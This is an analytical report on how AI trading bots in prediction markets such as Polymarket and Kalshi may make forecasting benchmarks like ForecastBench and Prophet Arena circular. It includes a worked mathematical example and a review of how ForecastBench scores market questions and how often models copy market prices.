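Speed trading is most common in very short cryptocurrency contracts. Chepkova describes one wallet that reportedly turned about $300 into more than $400,000 in a month on 15-minute contracts. Its bot tracked prices on crypto exchanges such as Binance and bought on Polymarket before the odds caught up. The bot needed fast data and an estimate of how a Bitcoin move changes the odds, but no language model. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* reports that five-minute, fifteen-minute and four-hour crypto contracts on Polymarket together reached about $30 million to $40 million in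 trading a day by March 2026. Political contracts on Polymarket averaged about $23 million a day in July, based on Pew Research Center's monthly total, though the two sources may count volume differently.

Copy trading adds AI forecasts to a market only if the copied trader uses them. In *Classifying Insider Trading Risk*, the Anti-Corruption Data Collective found that in markets on major military events, the wallets with the highest returns bet first, and large wallets and bots followed. It considers this consistent with traders watching the blockchain for signs of inside information and copying the bets they find. If so, the information came from people who knew about the event, even though bots helped move the price.

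Copiers also struggle to match the results of the wallets they follow, because of delays, fees and the effect of their own orders on the price. Jia and Sun built a copy-trading system to test this. It includes several language-model agents that explain why a wallet might have made a trade, but these agents don't recommend trades. So a trading system can contain a language model without adding an AI forecast to the price.

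### Where the popular figures come from

Most of the widely repeated numbers on bots and AI don't support the claims people attach to them. Bloomberg's figure, that 5% of wallets account for 75% of volume, is the easiest to check because the rule behind it is public and anyone can apply it to the blockchain. Jeff (2026), in *70% of the profits from the head wallet come from bots*, an essay for the investment firm IOSG, says these wallets "appear to be bots". That is a fair description, but the rule identifies them by how often they traded.

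Chepkova reports that 14 of the 20 most profitable Polymarket wallets are bots, based on "a simple review" of the public leaderboard. She doesn't say who did the review or how bots were identified, so the claim is unverified. Fourteen out of 20 is 70%, which may be the source of the number in Jeff's title. If so, the title presents a share of wallets as a share of profits.

*880 Bots, 9,702 Humans* gives a more detailed count. Its publisher, 0xinsider, which sells Polymarket analytics, classified 880 of 10,582 accounts (8.3%) as bots and attributed $16.6 billion of the sample's $36.2 billion in volume to them, or 46%. The company lists the signs it looked for, including trading frequency, time of day and response speed, but outsiders can't reproduce the classification from that list. The sample also leans heavily towards winners, so it can't represent Polymarket as a whole. The bots made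 $114 million and the humans made $129 million. Because one trader's gain on an exchange is another's loss, traders outside the sample must have lost at least as much as the two groups gained in total, before any fees or rewards.

blocmates' *Is the Human Layer in Crypto Dying?* repeats the count of 880 bots, and adds that AI agents make up about 18% of prediction-market volume and that over 30% of Polymarket wallets use them. Neither addition has a traceable method, and both are unverified. The claim about wallets is also hard to believe. Thirty percent of the two million wallets in Bloomberg's analysis would be 600,000, while the trade-count rule found only about 100,000 bots, many of them presumably with no AI model. The other half a million agents would have to trade so rarely that they looked like casual bettors. Almost half of all the wallets made or lost less than $10.

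The 30% figure changes meaning as people repeat it. The Synthesis AI's *The Price Machine* gives it as the automated share of "all wallet activity", replacing AI agents with automation in general and wallets with activity. Readers could take activity to mean trading volume. Unverified claims that AI accounts for over 30% or 42% of volume also circulate, and the 42% figure has no traceable origin. Even if accurate, neither figure would show how much weight AI forecasts carry in market prices.

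### Traders who use AI forecasts

The best-documented traders that use AI forecasts come from research projects. *Prediction Arena* (2026) runs language-model agents on Kalshi and Polymarket with real money. On Polymarket, the agents research events, record their conclusions about markets and strategies, and place orders that execute immediately. This shows that AI agents can trade on their forecasts without a human placing the orders, though a few research accounts probably have little effect on busy markets.

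In July 2026, Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* that the founder of Preseen, a forecasting start-up, had told him its AI turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes the claim but cites no trading records. He also met a founder who claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%, and Kalshi and Polymarket by similar margins. He attributes the stock-market claim to FutureSearch, whose first AI traders used play money in January 2024.

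If Preseen's account is true, its effect on prices probably matters more than the two million dollars involved, which is tiny next to Kalshi's monthly volume. When Alexander asked whether the founder could do it again, he said no, because there was only so much easy money on Kalshi and his AI had already taken it all. He added that people with similar AIs were starting to compete with him. Easy money disappears when prices move towards the better forecast, so his account implies that AI forecasts had already changed prices in many Kalshi markets. Part of the AI's advantage may have come from covering so many markets. Alexander points out that a person might spend hours finding and researching one mispriced market, then be able to invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects, while an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week.

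Polystrat, from the software company Valory, offers similar trading to individuals. Valory's co-founder David Minarsch, quoted by Chepkova, calls it an autonomous AI agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user. His description doesn't establish how many people use Polystrat, how much it trades or how closely its orders follow a model's probabilities.

Some products called "AI trading agents" make no forecasts. In September 2026, the US investing app Public launched agents that trade Kalshi contracts. According to *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up* (Grigera Naón, 2026), a user describes a strategy, the AI turns it into fixed rules, and the user approves the rules before they run as ordinary code. For example, an agent might buy a contract on an interest-rate cut whenever the price falls below 40 cents. The AI wrote that rule, but the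 user chose the threshold. If the user based the threshold on a chatbot's estimate, the order does depend on an AI forecast and the user is an AI forecasting trader, but Kalshi would receive the same order either way.

Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract and then trades by hand is harder still to detect. A frequency rule would class this person as human because they trade only occasionally. A test based on trading hours would show normal gaps for sleep, and the order would come through the exchange's app like any other. The available counts would be the same whether such traders were a small minority or a majority of everyone who trades on the news.

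### Political and world-event markets

Figures for a whole exchange are almost no help in estimating how much bots trade in the markets that benchmarks use. Politics made up 6% of Polymarket's volume in July 2026. If bots did 75% of all trading there, they could have done all the political trading or none of it, because the other 25% is more than enough to account for politics.

Automation is probably heaviest in short cryptocurrency contracts, where fractions of a second matter and bots can get the price from outside exchanges. Chepkova suggests that elections and sports leave more room for human judgement. These slower markets also suit language models, since a model that takes five minutes to research a question is too slow for a five-minute contract but loses little on a three-month one. A market with few bots may therefore still have a lot of AI forecasting.

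Pew Research Center's data fit the idea that political markets have fewer high-speed bots. Among accounts that made at least 75% of their trades on one topic, those focused on politics made a median of 13 trades in six weeks, compared with 69 for sports and 59 for cryptocurrency. But this comparison would leave out an AI forecaster that bets on hundreds of questions across many topics, because no single topic would make up 75% of its trades.

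Trading was heavily concentrated in Crane and Strumpf's election data too, though less so by purchases than by volume. Accounts with more than 5,000 trades did 78.7% of all trading by volume. They made only about 39% of purchases, based on the dollar figures for contracts with a clear party alignment. Crane and Strumpf treat purchases as the better guide to where traders committed new money. The data date from 2024, before most of the AI products described above, so neither figure measures how much AI trades in elections now.

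More recent evidence on world events is sparse. Of Dubach's 600 markets, 348 were on cryptocurrency, 35 on geopolitics and fewer than ten on politics. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports a surge in AI trading bots that forecast outcomes from news and market signals. It also reports that Polymarket's daily active users have more than tripled in a year, to over 150,000, so human trading may have grown too.

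AI forecasts could strongly affect prices in some of these markets even if AI traders are a tiny part of the exchange. In a thinly traded market on a military strike or a bank failure, a few thousand dollars from one account that trades on a model's forecasts could set the price an evaluator records.

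## Which comparisons with the market become circular

Comparing a model's forecasts with a market price is circular if the result depends partly on similar AI systems having helped set that price. For example, the model's forecasts can end up closer to the price because such systems are trading, even if the model has become no more skilled. Its Brier score avoids this problem because it is calculated from the forecasts and the outcomes, without the price.

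### The circularity argument

The argument has three premises: AI forecasts have a positive weight in the price, the tested model is the same kind of system as the models that made those forecasts, and the evaluator presents the price as people's view. If all three hold, the gap between the model and the price differs from the gap between AI and people, and the evaluator can't work out by how much from the score alone.

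Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the British forecasting start-up Mantic, told reporters that some customers already use its forecasts when making trading decisions, and that the effect on markets, by which he seems to have meant financial markets in general, is probably small so far (The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*). FutureSearch bets on Kalshi where its AI's forecasts differ from the market price, with a portfolio that started at $100,000 (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*). These bets probably give AI forecasts some influence on at least a few Kalshi prices, but an evaluator can infer very little from this about any particular baseline.

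Evaluators do present market prices as the view of people. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) introduces Prophet Arena, a benchmark of Kalshi questions, and treats a model that beats the price as having an advantage over "the aggregated human consensus". The paper also calls the benchmark resistant to contamination, but only in the sense that models can't have seen the outcomes in training, which is a separate problem from circularity.

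A Brier score against the outcome is usually not circular, because neither the forecast nor the outcome normally depends on who traded. But a model that saw the market price may have copied it, in which case its score partly reflects the forecasts of other people and models. AI traders can also influence the outcome when the question is about a market price itself, such as whether a candidate's contract will close above 50 cents on Friday.

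### A constructed example

Suppose an event has a true probability *q*. People forecast *h*, AI traders forecast *a*, and the price is

*m* = (1 − *w*)*h* + *w* *a*,

where *w* is the price weight of the AI forecasts. A market of Kelly bettors would produce a price of this form. Suppose also that both forecasts are right on average, that their errors around *q* have a standard deviation of 0.10, and that the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.3. People don't consult AI, there are no fees, and *w* is the same for every question.

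These numbers are hypothetical, though the assumed correlation of 0.3 has some empirical support. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) tested ten models on 150 Kalshi markets without showing them the prices, and found correlations of 0.19 to 0.41 between the models' errors and the market's. It measured errors against outcomes because nobody can observe the true probability, so its correlations aren't directly comparable with the assumed figure.

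A forecast's expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *q*) plus its average squared error around *q*. The first part is the same for every forecaster, so the expected market edge is the price's squared error minus the model's. Now test a model that always gives the same forecast as the AI traders. Its squared error is 0.10², or 0.01, and so is that of the people. If AI forecasts have half the weight, the price's squared error is

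0.25 × (0.01 + 0.01 + 2 × 0.003) = 0.0065,

and the model's market edge is 0.0065 − 0.01 = −0.0035. The model is exactly as accurate as people but appears to be worse than the crowd, because human and AI errors partly cancel in the price.

The table below adds a second case, in which the AI traders' error halves to 0.05, and so does the model's as a result. In this case, the model's true edge over people is 0.0075 in every row.

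| Price weight of AI (*w*) | Edge over price, AI as accurate as people | Squared distance from price | Edge over price, AI error halved | Squared distance from price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0140 | 0.0075 | 0.0095 |
| 0.1 | −0.0013 | 0.0113 | 0.0059 | 0.0077 |
| 0.5 | −0.0035 | 0.0035 | 0.0014 | 0.0024 |
| 0.9 | −0.0013 | 0.0001 | −0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When AI forecasts have half the weight in the price, the better model keeps less than a fifth of its advantage over the price. Above a weight of about 79%, the model scores slightly worse than the price, even though its squared error is a quarter of that of the human forecasts. At 100%, the price is the model's own forecast, so the advantage is zero however good or bad the model is.

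### Closeness to the price

Some evaluators score a model before the question resolves, by the distance between its forecast and the market price. AI trading distorts this measure the most. In the example, the distance between the model's forecast and the price is (1 − *w*) times the distance between the model's forecast and the people's. As the AI weight *w* rises from 0 to 0.5, the squared distance falls from 0.014 to 0.0035. A developer who used this measure would report a fourfold improvement even though the model hadn't changed.

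Closeness to the market price also favours models that resemble the AI traders. For example, a statistical model could be just as accurate as one that shares the traders' forecasts, but have errors that correlate at 0.3 with those of both groups. At an AI weight of 0.5, its squared distance from the price would be 0.0105, three times that of the other model. An evaluator using closeness would rank the two far apart despite their equal accuracy.

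On Prophet Arena contracts that resolved yes, most models gave probabilities close to the market's, though usually somewhat more cautious. Yang and colleagues attribute the closeness to the market prices in the models' prompts, which is the most likely explanation. But hiding the prices wouldn't make closeness a reliable way to judge forecasts, because a model's forecast can also be close to the price when similar models have traded in that market.

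### Market edge and the "human crowd"

AI traders affect market edge only by changing how accurate the price is. The statistical model in the example has an expected edge of −0.0035, the same as the traders' own model, because both are equally accurate and are compared with the same price. The comparison can therefore mislead even if the tested model doesn't resemble the traders' models.

The comparison can mislead in either direction. If the AI traders forecast badly, with an error of 0.20, and have half the weight in the price, the price's squared error rises to 0.0155. A new model that forecasts only as well as people would then have a squared error 0.0055 lower than the price's, and its developer might announce that it had beaten the crowd.

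The claim "Our model has matched the human crowd" can be an understatement for the same reason. At an AI weight of 0.5, a model that supplies the price's AI forecasts and ties with the price must have an error of about 0.069. That makes it about 0.005 better than people on the Brier score, a large edge by the standards of real evaluations. At a weight of 1, any such model would tie with the price, whatever its error.

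In Prophet Arena, the best model's lead over the market is smaller than the shift in the constructed example. Yang and colleagues scored 23 models on 1,367 Kalshi events that resolved before 11 October 2025, 76% of them about sports. Every model received the same news summaries and the latest prices, and the researchers excluded forecasts made within three hours of resolution. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.184 and the market 0.187, each with a 95% interval of ±0.006. The overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, since both scores come from the same events, but a lead of 0.003 is weak evidence of one.

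An AI weight of 0.5 would be high for Kalshi sports markets in 2025. At a weight of 0.1, the shift for an equally accurate model is only 0.0013. GPT-5 could see the market price, so copying is probably a larger problem with reading its result as parity with people. On a subset of 100 events, models that saw only market data did almost as well on average as those that also had news, while those that had neither did worst.

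### Trends over time

Changes in AI models' edge over the market price across several years reflect changes in the price as well as in the models. Suppose AI forecasts had no weight in the price in one year and half the weight two years later, and the AI error halved in between. The model's edge over people would rise from 0 to 0.0075, but its edge over the price only from 0 to 0.0014. If the final weight were 0.79, the edge over the price would not rise at all.

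An unchanged model can appear to get worse. If a developer froze the original model and AI traders of equal skill gradually took half the weight in the price, the model's edge would fall from 0 to −0.0035. An evaluator would need more than 1,000 independent questions with probabilities near 50% to detect a change of that size, so many such shifts would go unnoticed in practice.

### Trading profit

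A trader's profit depends on the price they pay. Yang and colleagues distinguish the Brier score, which measures how close a forecast is to the outcome, from the return on bets, which measures how much the forecast improves on the current market price. They also show that a forecaster with a worse Brier score can earn a higher return.

To see how AI trading changes profit in the constructed example, suppose one extra trader follows the model's forecast. The trader buys one "yes" contract for each percentage point the forecast is above the price, or one "no" contract for each point it is below. The trader pays no fees and is too small to move the price.

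| | No AI weight in the price | AI weight of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model as accurate as people | 70 cents per question | 0 |
| Model with half the error | 85 cents per question | 19 cents per question |

A model that forecasts no better than people can still make money when the price reflects only human forecasts. Its errors differ from theirs, so on average the truth lies halfway between the price and the model's forecast, and trading in the direction of the model's forecast is profitable. Once AI forecasts have half the weight in the price, the price is already at that midpoint and the profit disappears, even though the model's forecasts are as accurate as before.

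A profit is evidence that the market price could have been more accurate at the time, but a lack of profit is poor evidence that a model forecasts badly. Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch's portfolio gained 6% between June and early September 2026, and ranks the seven-month run by Preseen's founder as the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. If either trader stops making money as rivals enter, the forecasts behind the trades may still be as accurate as before.

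The same caution applies to simulated profits. In Prophet Arena, Yang and colleagues simulated betting a dollar on each contract, on the side the model's forecast favoured. Bets based on GPT-5's forecasts returned 94.3 cents per dollar on average, the most of the five models they highlight, and bets based on the market's probabilities returned 89.9 cents. Since the market-based bets also lost money, trading costs probably explain part of the models' losses, and the returns don't show that GPT-5 forecasts worse than the people on Kalshi.

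*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026) simulated trading on Polymarket in more detail. Between 6 and 12 February 2026 it recorded 38,666 markets, of which 5,097 had resolved and had both news and a record of the order book. Seven models, which were shown the prices, made 36,165 predictions from these snapshots. A model could skip a market, and the simulation ignored any decision with a confidence below 0.6. For each remaining decision, it spent $10 times the model's stated confidence on the contracts on offer, starting with the cheapest. The overall return is total profit divided by total money invested.

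Only Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash and Google's Gemini-3-Flash made a profit, returning 17.6% and 6.2%. Cheng and colleagues point to a few unusually large gains from confident, correct bets on events that the market had priced as unlikely. The markets also came from a single week, so a few events could account for much of the difference between the models. If MiMo had traded with real money on a large scale, its purchases would have used up the cheap offers, and the next trader using the same model would have earned less.

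The five models that lost money may still have forecast as well as the people in those markets. PolyBench doesn't show whether they did, because Cheng and colleagues chose not to calculate Brier scores, arguing that volatile markets lack reliable reference probabilities. But a Brier score is calculated from only the forecast and the outcome, so they could have scored the forecasts without using market prices if they had asked each model for a probability on every question.

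### Why rankings on shared questions survive

A model's market edge is the market's Brier score minus the model's. The market's score is the same for every model as long as all the models answer the same questions and the evaluator uses the same prices. In Prophet Arena, the market scored 0.187 and Llama-4-Scout scored 0.219, so Llama-4-Scout's edge is −0.032. GPT-5's edge is 0.003. If AI traders had improved the market's score to 0.180, the edges would have been −0.039 for Llama-4-Scout and −0.004 for GPT-5. GPT-5 would no longer beat the market, but it would still lead Llama-4-Scout by 0.035.

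In *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, Vaticinus Research (2026) proves that ranking models by market edge gives the same order as ranking them by Brier score, and confirms this in all 25 rounds of ForecastBench questions it checked. Vaticinus builds forecasting systems and published the paper itself without peer review, but the proof is simple algebra that readers can check.

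A ranking that holds up despite contamination can still reward models for copying the market price. In ForecastBench's July 2024 round, the market price had a Brier score of 0.069, and all 130 model configurations did worse. Of the top 15 configurations, 14 had the price in their prompts, including the leader, a version of GPT-4o.

Rankings can go wrong when forecasters answer different questions. In the same round, 23 superforecasters each answered some of 56 market questions. Their rankings by edge and by Brier score had a correlation of only 0.36, and the person who came first by edge was fifteenth by Brier score. Vaticinus Research then adjusted for the difficulty of each question by comparing forecasters who had answered the same ones. The two rankings then agreed again, because the price no longer affected either.

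The adjustment requires models to have forecast some of the same questions. If two models have no questions in common, the market price may be the evaluator's only way to compare them, and the weight of AI traders in that price then matters. In the constructed example, a model with an error of 0.10 has an edge of 0 in markets without AI traders. A slightly better model, with an error of 0.09, has an edge of −0.0016 in markets where AI traders with an error of 0.10 have half the weight. The better model ranks lower only because it was compared with a more accurate price.

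Even without AI traders, the choice of questions has a large effect on market edge. Lee and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's just after markets opened but 83% higher just before they closed. It was 30% lower where the price was between 40 and 60 cents and 69% higher where the price was above 90 cents or below 10. They give no confidence intervals, but the pattern is similar across most of the models. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), which analyzed about 423,000 forecasts on ForecastBench, also found that the average forecaster did best relative to the price where the market was least certain. Edge differed by 0.035 between the most and least certain markets, ten times the shift that AI traders cause in the constructed example.

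This affects a prominent comparison between AI and people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, announced that an AI system had ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions for the first time (*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*). The superforecasters answered their questions in July 2024 and the AI system answered different ones later, so the ranking relies on market prices from both periods. If AI traders made prices more accurate in between, the AI system faced a harder standard than the superforecasters did.

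Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that forecasting scores have an absolute meaning only when compared with those of groups whose ability people already understand, such as members of the public or CIA analysts. If a market price no longer represents such a group, a leaderboard based on it can show which model is best but not whether any of them is good.

### When a model ties with the price or adds nothing to it

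A model may fail to improve on a market price because it has no new information, or because AI traders have already traded on the information it has. The result looks the same either way, so interpreting it requires other evidence.

The Financial Times compared how well an AI forecasting system, the market and superforecasters predicted the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. *Not So Fast*, a post by Good Judgment, which sells the superforecasters' predictions, summarises the results. The test replayed past decisions, with controls to keep later information from the AI, and the AI did about as well as the market. The newspaper concluded that the system can't yet judge where the market is wrong.

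Copying the market price can explain this tie, even if no AI systems traded in the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, the system listed Polymarket and CME FedWatch, a tool that derives probabilities from interest-rate futures, as starting points for its forecast. Its explanation for April 2026 described heavy reliance on such trackers. A system that starts from the price and adjusts it only slightly will tie with the price.

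The superforecasters make the test more informative, because their record suggests that these prices could have been better. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* reports that an earlier Financial Times article found them 30% more accurate on average than futures markets on Federal Reserve decisions in 2024 and 2025. In September 2025, they put the chance of a cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. The Fed did cut, but a forecast of 92% would still have a Brier score of only 0.0064, so a single decision like this provides very little evidence. The Fed meets eight times a year, and the whole test probably covered about 14 decisions.

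Vaticinus Research has much more data. It tests whether a language model's forecast helps predict the outcome once the price is known, rather than whether the forecast beats the price. This test is more useful for someone who wants to combine the two, since a forecast can be less accurate than the price and still add useful information. Vaticinus first fits a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then adds the language model's forecast and measures how much the fit improves. Any added variable improves the fit by chance, by about 1/(2*N*) with *N* questions, so Vaticinus subtracts that amount.

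Across 370,972 forecasts from July 2024 to May 2026, the improvement averaged about 0.001 nats, the natural-logarithm unit of log loss. This is equivalent to raising the probability of the actual outcome by about 0.1%, for example from 60% to 60.06%. For the superforecasters in July 2024, the improvement was 0.09 nats, or roughly 10%. On the 56 questions that both the superforecasters and the models answered, the improvement was 0.084 nats for the superforecasters and −0.003 for the models. The 95% interval for the gap runs from 0.004 to 0.177 nats, so its size is very uncertain.

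The models' contribution didn't grow over the two years, and Vaticinus concludes that larger and newer models have not become better at adding information that the market price lacks. Outside teams' AI systems, which did their own research, contributed slightly more, 0.004 nats, but nearly all of that came from one round.

The constructed example shows why this trend is inconclusive. With no AI weight in the price, the best average of the price and an equally accurate model has a squared error of 0.0065, against 0.01 for the price alone, so adding the model reduces the error by 0.0035. At an AI weight of 0.5, the price is already that best average, and adding the model doesn't reduce the error. If the AI error has also halved by then, adding the model reduces the error by 0.0015, less than half the original reduction, even though the model is now much more accurate than people.

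The superforecasters' result doesn't rule out AI trading as an explanation either. If the price reflected only the AI traders' forecasts, adding AI forecasts would not improve it, but adding human forecasts still would. Vaticinus found this pattern in July 2024. The date is a better argument against AI trading as the explanation, because such trading had barely begun and the models of the time were weak forecasters, so AI forecasts probably had little weight in those prices. This argument is much weaker for 2026. ForecastBench has no newer superforecaster forecasts, so nobody can check whether skilled people would still improve on its market prices.

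The models' performance without the price suggests that lack of knowledge is the main cause. Dominus found that when ForecastBench's baseline models don't see the price, they score barely better on market questions than a forecaster who always answers 50%. Poor calibration could hide some useful information in their forecasts, but these models probably have little knowledge that AI traders could already have used. This conclusion doesn't extend to the specialised systems that FutureSearch, Mantic and Preseen build, which do far more research on each question.

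An evaluator can try to separate the two explanations by asking a group of people to forecast the same questions without access to prices or AI. If a model improves on the group's average but not on the price, its information was new to the group but already in the price. If it improves on neither, it probably knows nothing new. However, a small group knows less than a whole market, so human traders may have put the information the group lacked into the price. The evaluator would therefore also need trading records that show whether accounts known to follow AI models moved the price towards the model's forecast before the baseline price was recorded.

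## How market prices enter ForecastBench scores

The Forecasting Research Institute uses market prices twice in ForecastBench. It shows forecasters a price with each market question, and once the question resolves, it compares their error with that of a later price. The institute's claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters is based partly on these scores, so AI traders who helped set the prices could have affected that claim.

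### Market questions and dataset questions

A new round of 500 questions starts every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which the institute generates from templates and public data. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gives the example of whether the Philippines will have more riots in a certain 30-day period than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which the institute takes from four forecasting platforms. One market question was whether US health authorities would report 10,000 cases of H5 bird flu before January 2026.

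The overall score is the average of the scores on market questions and dataset questions, so traders on prediction markets can affect only the market half. In July 2026, 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a separate preliminary leaderboard that uses only dataset questions, so AI trading on prediction markets can't explain that result. But dataset questions suit AI. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that they come with long data series and clear base rates, and that developers now know what kinds of question to expect.

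### Four platforms and their bots

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025) listed 2,060 available market questions when they introduced ForecastBench: 915 from Polymarket, 722 from Metaculus, 405 from Manifold and 18 from the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Only Polymarket and Manifold are markets. Metaculus and RAND ask people for probabilities and combine the answers into a crowd forecast, which ForecastBench treats like a price. The influence of bots on a crowd forecast depends on how the platform combines the answers, not on money.

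Kalshi isn't one of the four platforms that supply ForecastBench's market questions, so the bets that FutureSearch and Preseen describe placing there could affect ForecastBench scores only indirectly, for example through arbitrageurs who also trade on Polymarket.

Contamination is most plausible for Polymarket and Manifold because both accept automated orders. Research agents and commercial bots already trade on Polymarket, and Chen, Zhu and Zheng found many automated purchases on Manifold.

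Metaculus runs separate tournaments for bots, such as its *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series*, which offered $58,000 in prizes and allowed no human involvement in the forecasts. Separate tournaments alone don't keep AI out of the figures that ForecastBench uses. Metaculus would also have to exclude bots from the crowd forecast on its ordinary questions, and even then, people who consult a chatbot before answering would bring AI forecasts into it. RAND supplies so few questions that bots there would hardly affect the scores.

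Karger and colleagues chose questions with high levels of "active human trading", reasoning that such questions tend to be better written. Trading volume doesn't show whether the traders are human, and busy markets may attract more bots than quiet ones.

### The freeze value and the due date

The institute chooses the questions ten days before forecasts are due and records each platform's current probability, called the freeze value. The delay originally left time to survey people on the same questions. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* that AI teams receive the questions at the start of the due date and have 24 hours to answer. Teams may use any method, including looking up the latest price.

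The human forecasters had the freeze value too. Dominus, who wrote the copier-line analysis under a pseudonym, found it on all 90 market questions in the human survey. One superforecaster wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". ForecastBench is therefore comparing people and AI systems that both had a market price to start from.

### How the institute scores a market question

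When ForecastBench began, the institute scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, then replaced each score once the outcome was known. Karger and colleagues justified this by saying that crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. The first published scores therefore mixed accuracy with closeness to the crowd, the measure that AI trading distorts most, though there was probably little AI trading in 2024.

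When a system did not forecast a market question, the institute originally entered the crowd forecast from the due date. Karger and colleagues acknowledged that this might seem too generous, but they did not want to give an advantage to teams that simply collected prices from the platforms' websites. The institute now enters 50% for a missing forecast and requires a system to answer at least 95% of questions.

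The current method adjusts for difficulty, because forecasters who joined at different times answered different questions. Bastani and colleagues state that the market's own Brier score serves as the measure of a market question's difficulty. Dominus read the benchmark's public code and found that the tournament leaderboard, where developers may use any method, takes the price from the due date. If *f* is the forecast, *m* the due-date price and *o* the outcome, the adjusted score is

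(*f* − *o*)² − (*m* − *o*)².

This score is market edge with the sign reversed, so a negative score means the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose the freeze value is 50%, the price rises to 55% by the due date, and the event happens. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 − 0.2025 = −0.0425. A model that copies the freeze value scores 0.25 − 0.2025 = 0.0475, which is worse than the market because the price it copied is out of date.

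A market's Brier score requires an outcome, so the adjustment can't apply to an unresolved question. Dominus also reproduced the superforecasters' published market score using only their 57 resolved questions. The institute therefore appears to have stopped scoring unresolved questions against the crowd's forecasts, at least on the tournament leaderboard.

A second leaderboard, the baseline leaderboard, is for models without tools or market prices. There the institute estimates difficulty from the forecasters' own results, counting a question as hard if models do worse on it than they usually do. AI traders can't affect this estimate by moving a price. The institute told Dominus that it uses market prices for the tournament because systems in the tournament can look things up, and that it plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

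### Why the published score can change when forecasts don't

Since March 2026 the institute has published its results as a Brier Index, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

(1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A perfect forecaster scores 100 on the index, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. The Forecasting Research Institute first described the index as strictly proper, like the Brier score. When a reader pointed out that this was wrong, the institute agreed and added that the leaderboard's ranking is unaffected.

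For market questions, the institute adds the average difficulty of all resolved questions to the adjusted score before taking the square root. That average was 0.0769 on 11 August 2026. The superforecasters' adjusted score was −0.0173, so the sum was 0.0596 and their index was 75.6.

In April, their index was 80.3. Their July 2024 forecasts and their adjusted score hadn't changed, but the average difficulty had risen by 37%, according to Dominus, which lowered the index. The average also rises when a batch of unpredictable questions resolves, so the increase isn't good evidence that bots were making prices worse.

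The same change affects comparisons between people and AI. In April, Good Judgment calculated from the published scores that the best AI system's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters', at 0.059 against 0.039. With August's average difficulty, both figures would be about 0.021 higher, so the same 0.020 gap would make the AI system's error only 33% larger. The adjusted scores are better for comparison because they don't depend on this average.

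### How much models copy

In 2025 GPT-4.5 was the best language model on ForecastBench's market questions, ahead of several newer models. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. It gave the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its median distance from the price was half a percentage point. They concluded that several models were simply copying the prices, and that the results for models that weren't given prices were a better guide to progress. On market questions those models' Brier scores were improving by 0.036 a year, compared with 0.015 on the tournament leaderboard.

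Leaving the price out of the prompt doesn't fully prevent copying. Paleka and colleagues warn that people's forecasts can also reach a model through its training data or a search engine. This can happen even when a benchmark asks only about future events, as ForecastBench does. Bastani and colleagues expect copying to become harder to control as more capable models start to look for relevant markets without being told to.

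Other systems' forecasts are also close to the market price, though the systems may not have copied it. Among 531 sets of forecasts, Dominus found 77 whose correlation with the market price was above 0.95, including nine above 0.99. One anonymous system near the top of the leaderboard was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions. However, about half of market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%. If the market price of an event is 1%, a competent forecaster who has never seen the price may well say 1% too. GPT-4.5's exact matches are harder to explain this way.

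The clearest evidence that seeing the market price helps comes from the institute's own models, which answer the same questions with and without it. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. The models did better with the price in 29 of the runs, and the median improvement was 15.7 index points.

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| Always answers 50% | 50 |
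| Institute's models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Institute's models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| Copies the freeze value | 70.93 |
| Copies the due-date price | 72.26 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The institute's models would have scored higher if they had copied the market price, because the price was a good forecast and their changes made it worse on average.

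### The copier line

Dominus proposes that the leaderboard should mark the score a forecaster would get by submitting the freeze value, and calls that score the copier line. A forecaster below the line would have scored higher by submitting the freeze value. In August 2026 the line was at 70.93, and 204 of the leaderboard's 273 entries were at or below it.

Dominus also tested each of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions against the market, repeatedly drawing random samples from an entry's questions to estimate how much its average adjusted score might vary by chance. With so many tests, a few entries will look better than the market by luck, so Dominus applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

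The analysis is a forum post that hasn't been peer reviewed, but it uses public data and code, and its calculations reproduce the institute's published scores. One weakness is its description of the main result. Dominus writes that the 442 entries did worse than "the price they were handed", but the adjusted score uses the due-date price, which is ten days newer than the freeze value and more accurate. Across 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. An entry could therefore improve on the price it was given and still count as worse than the market. On the published index, 35 of the 273 entries fall between the two prices.

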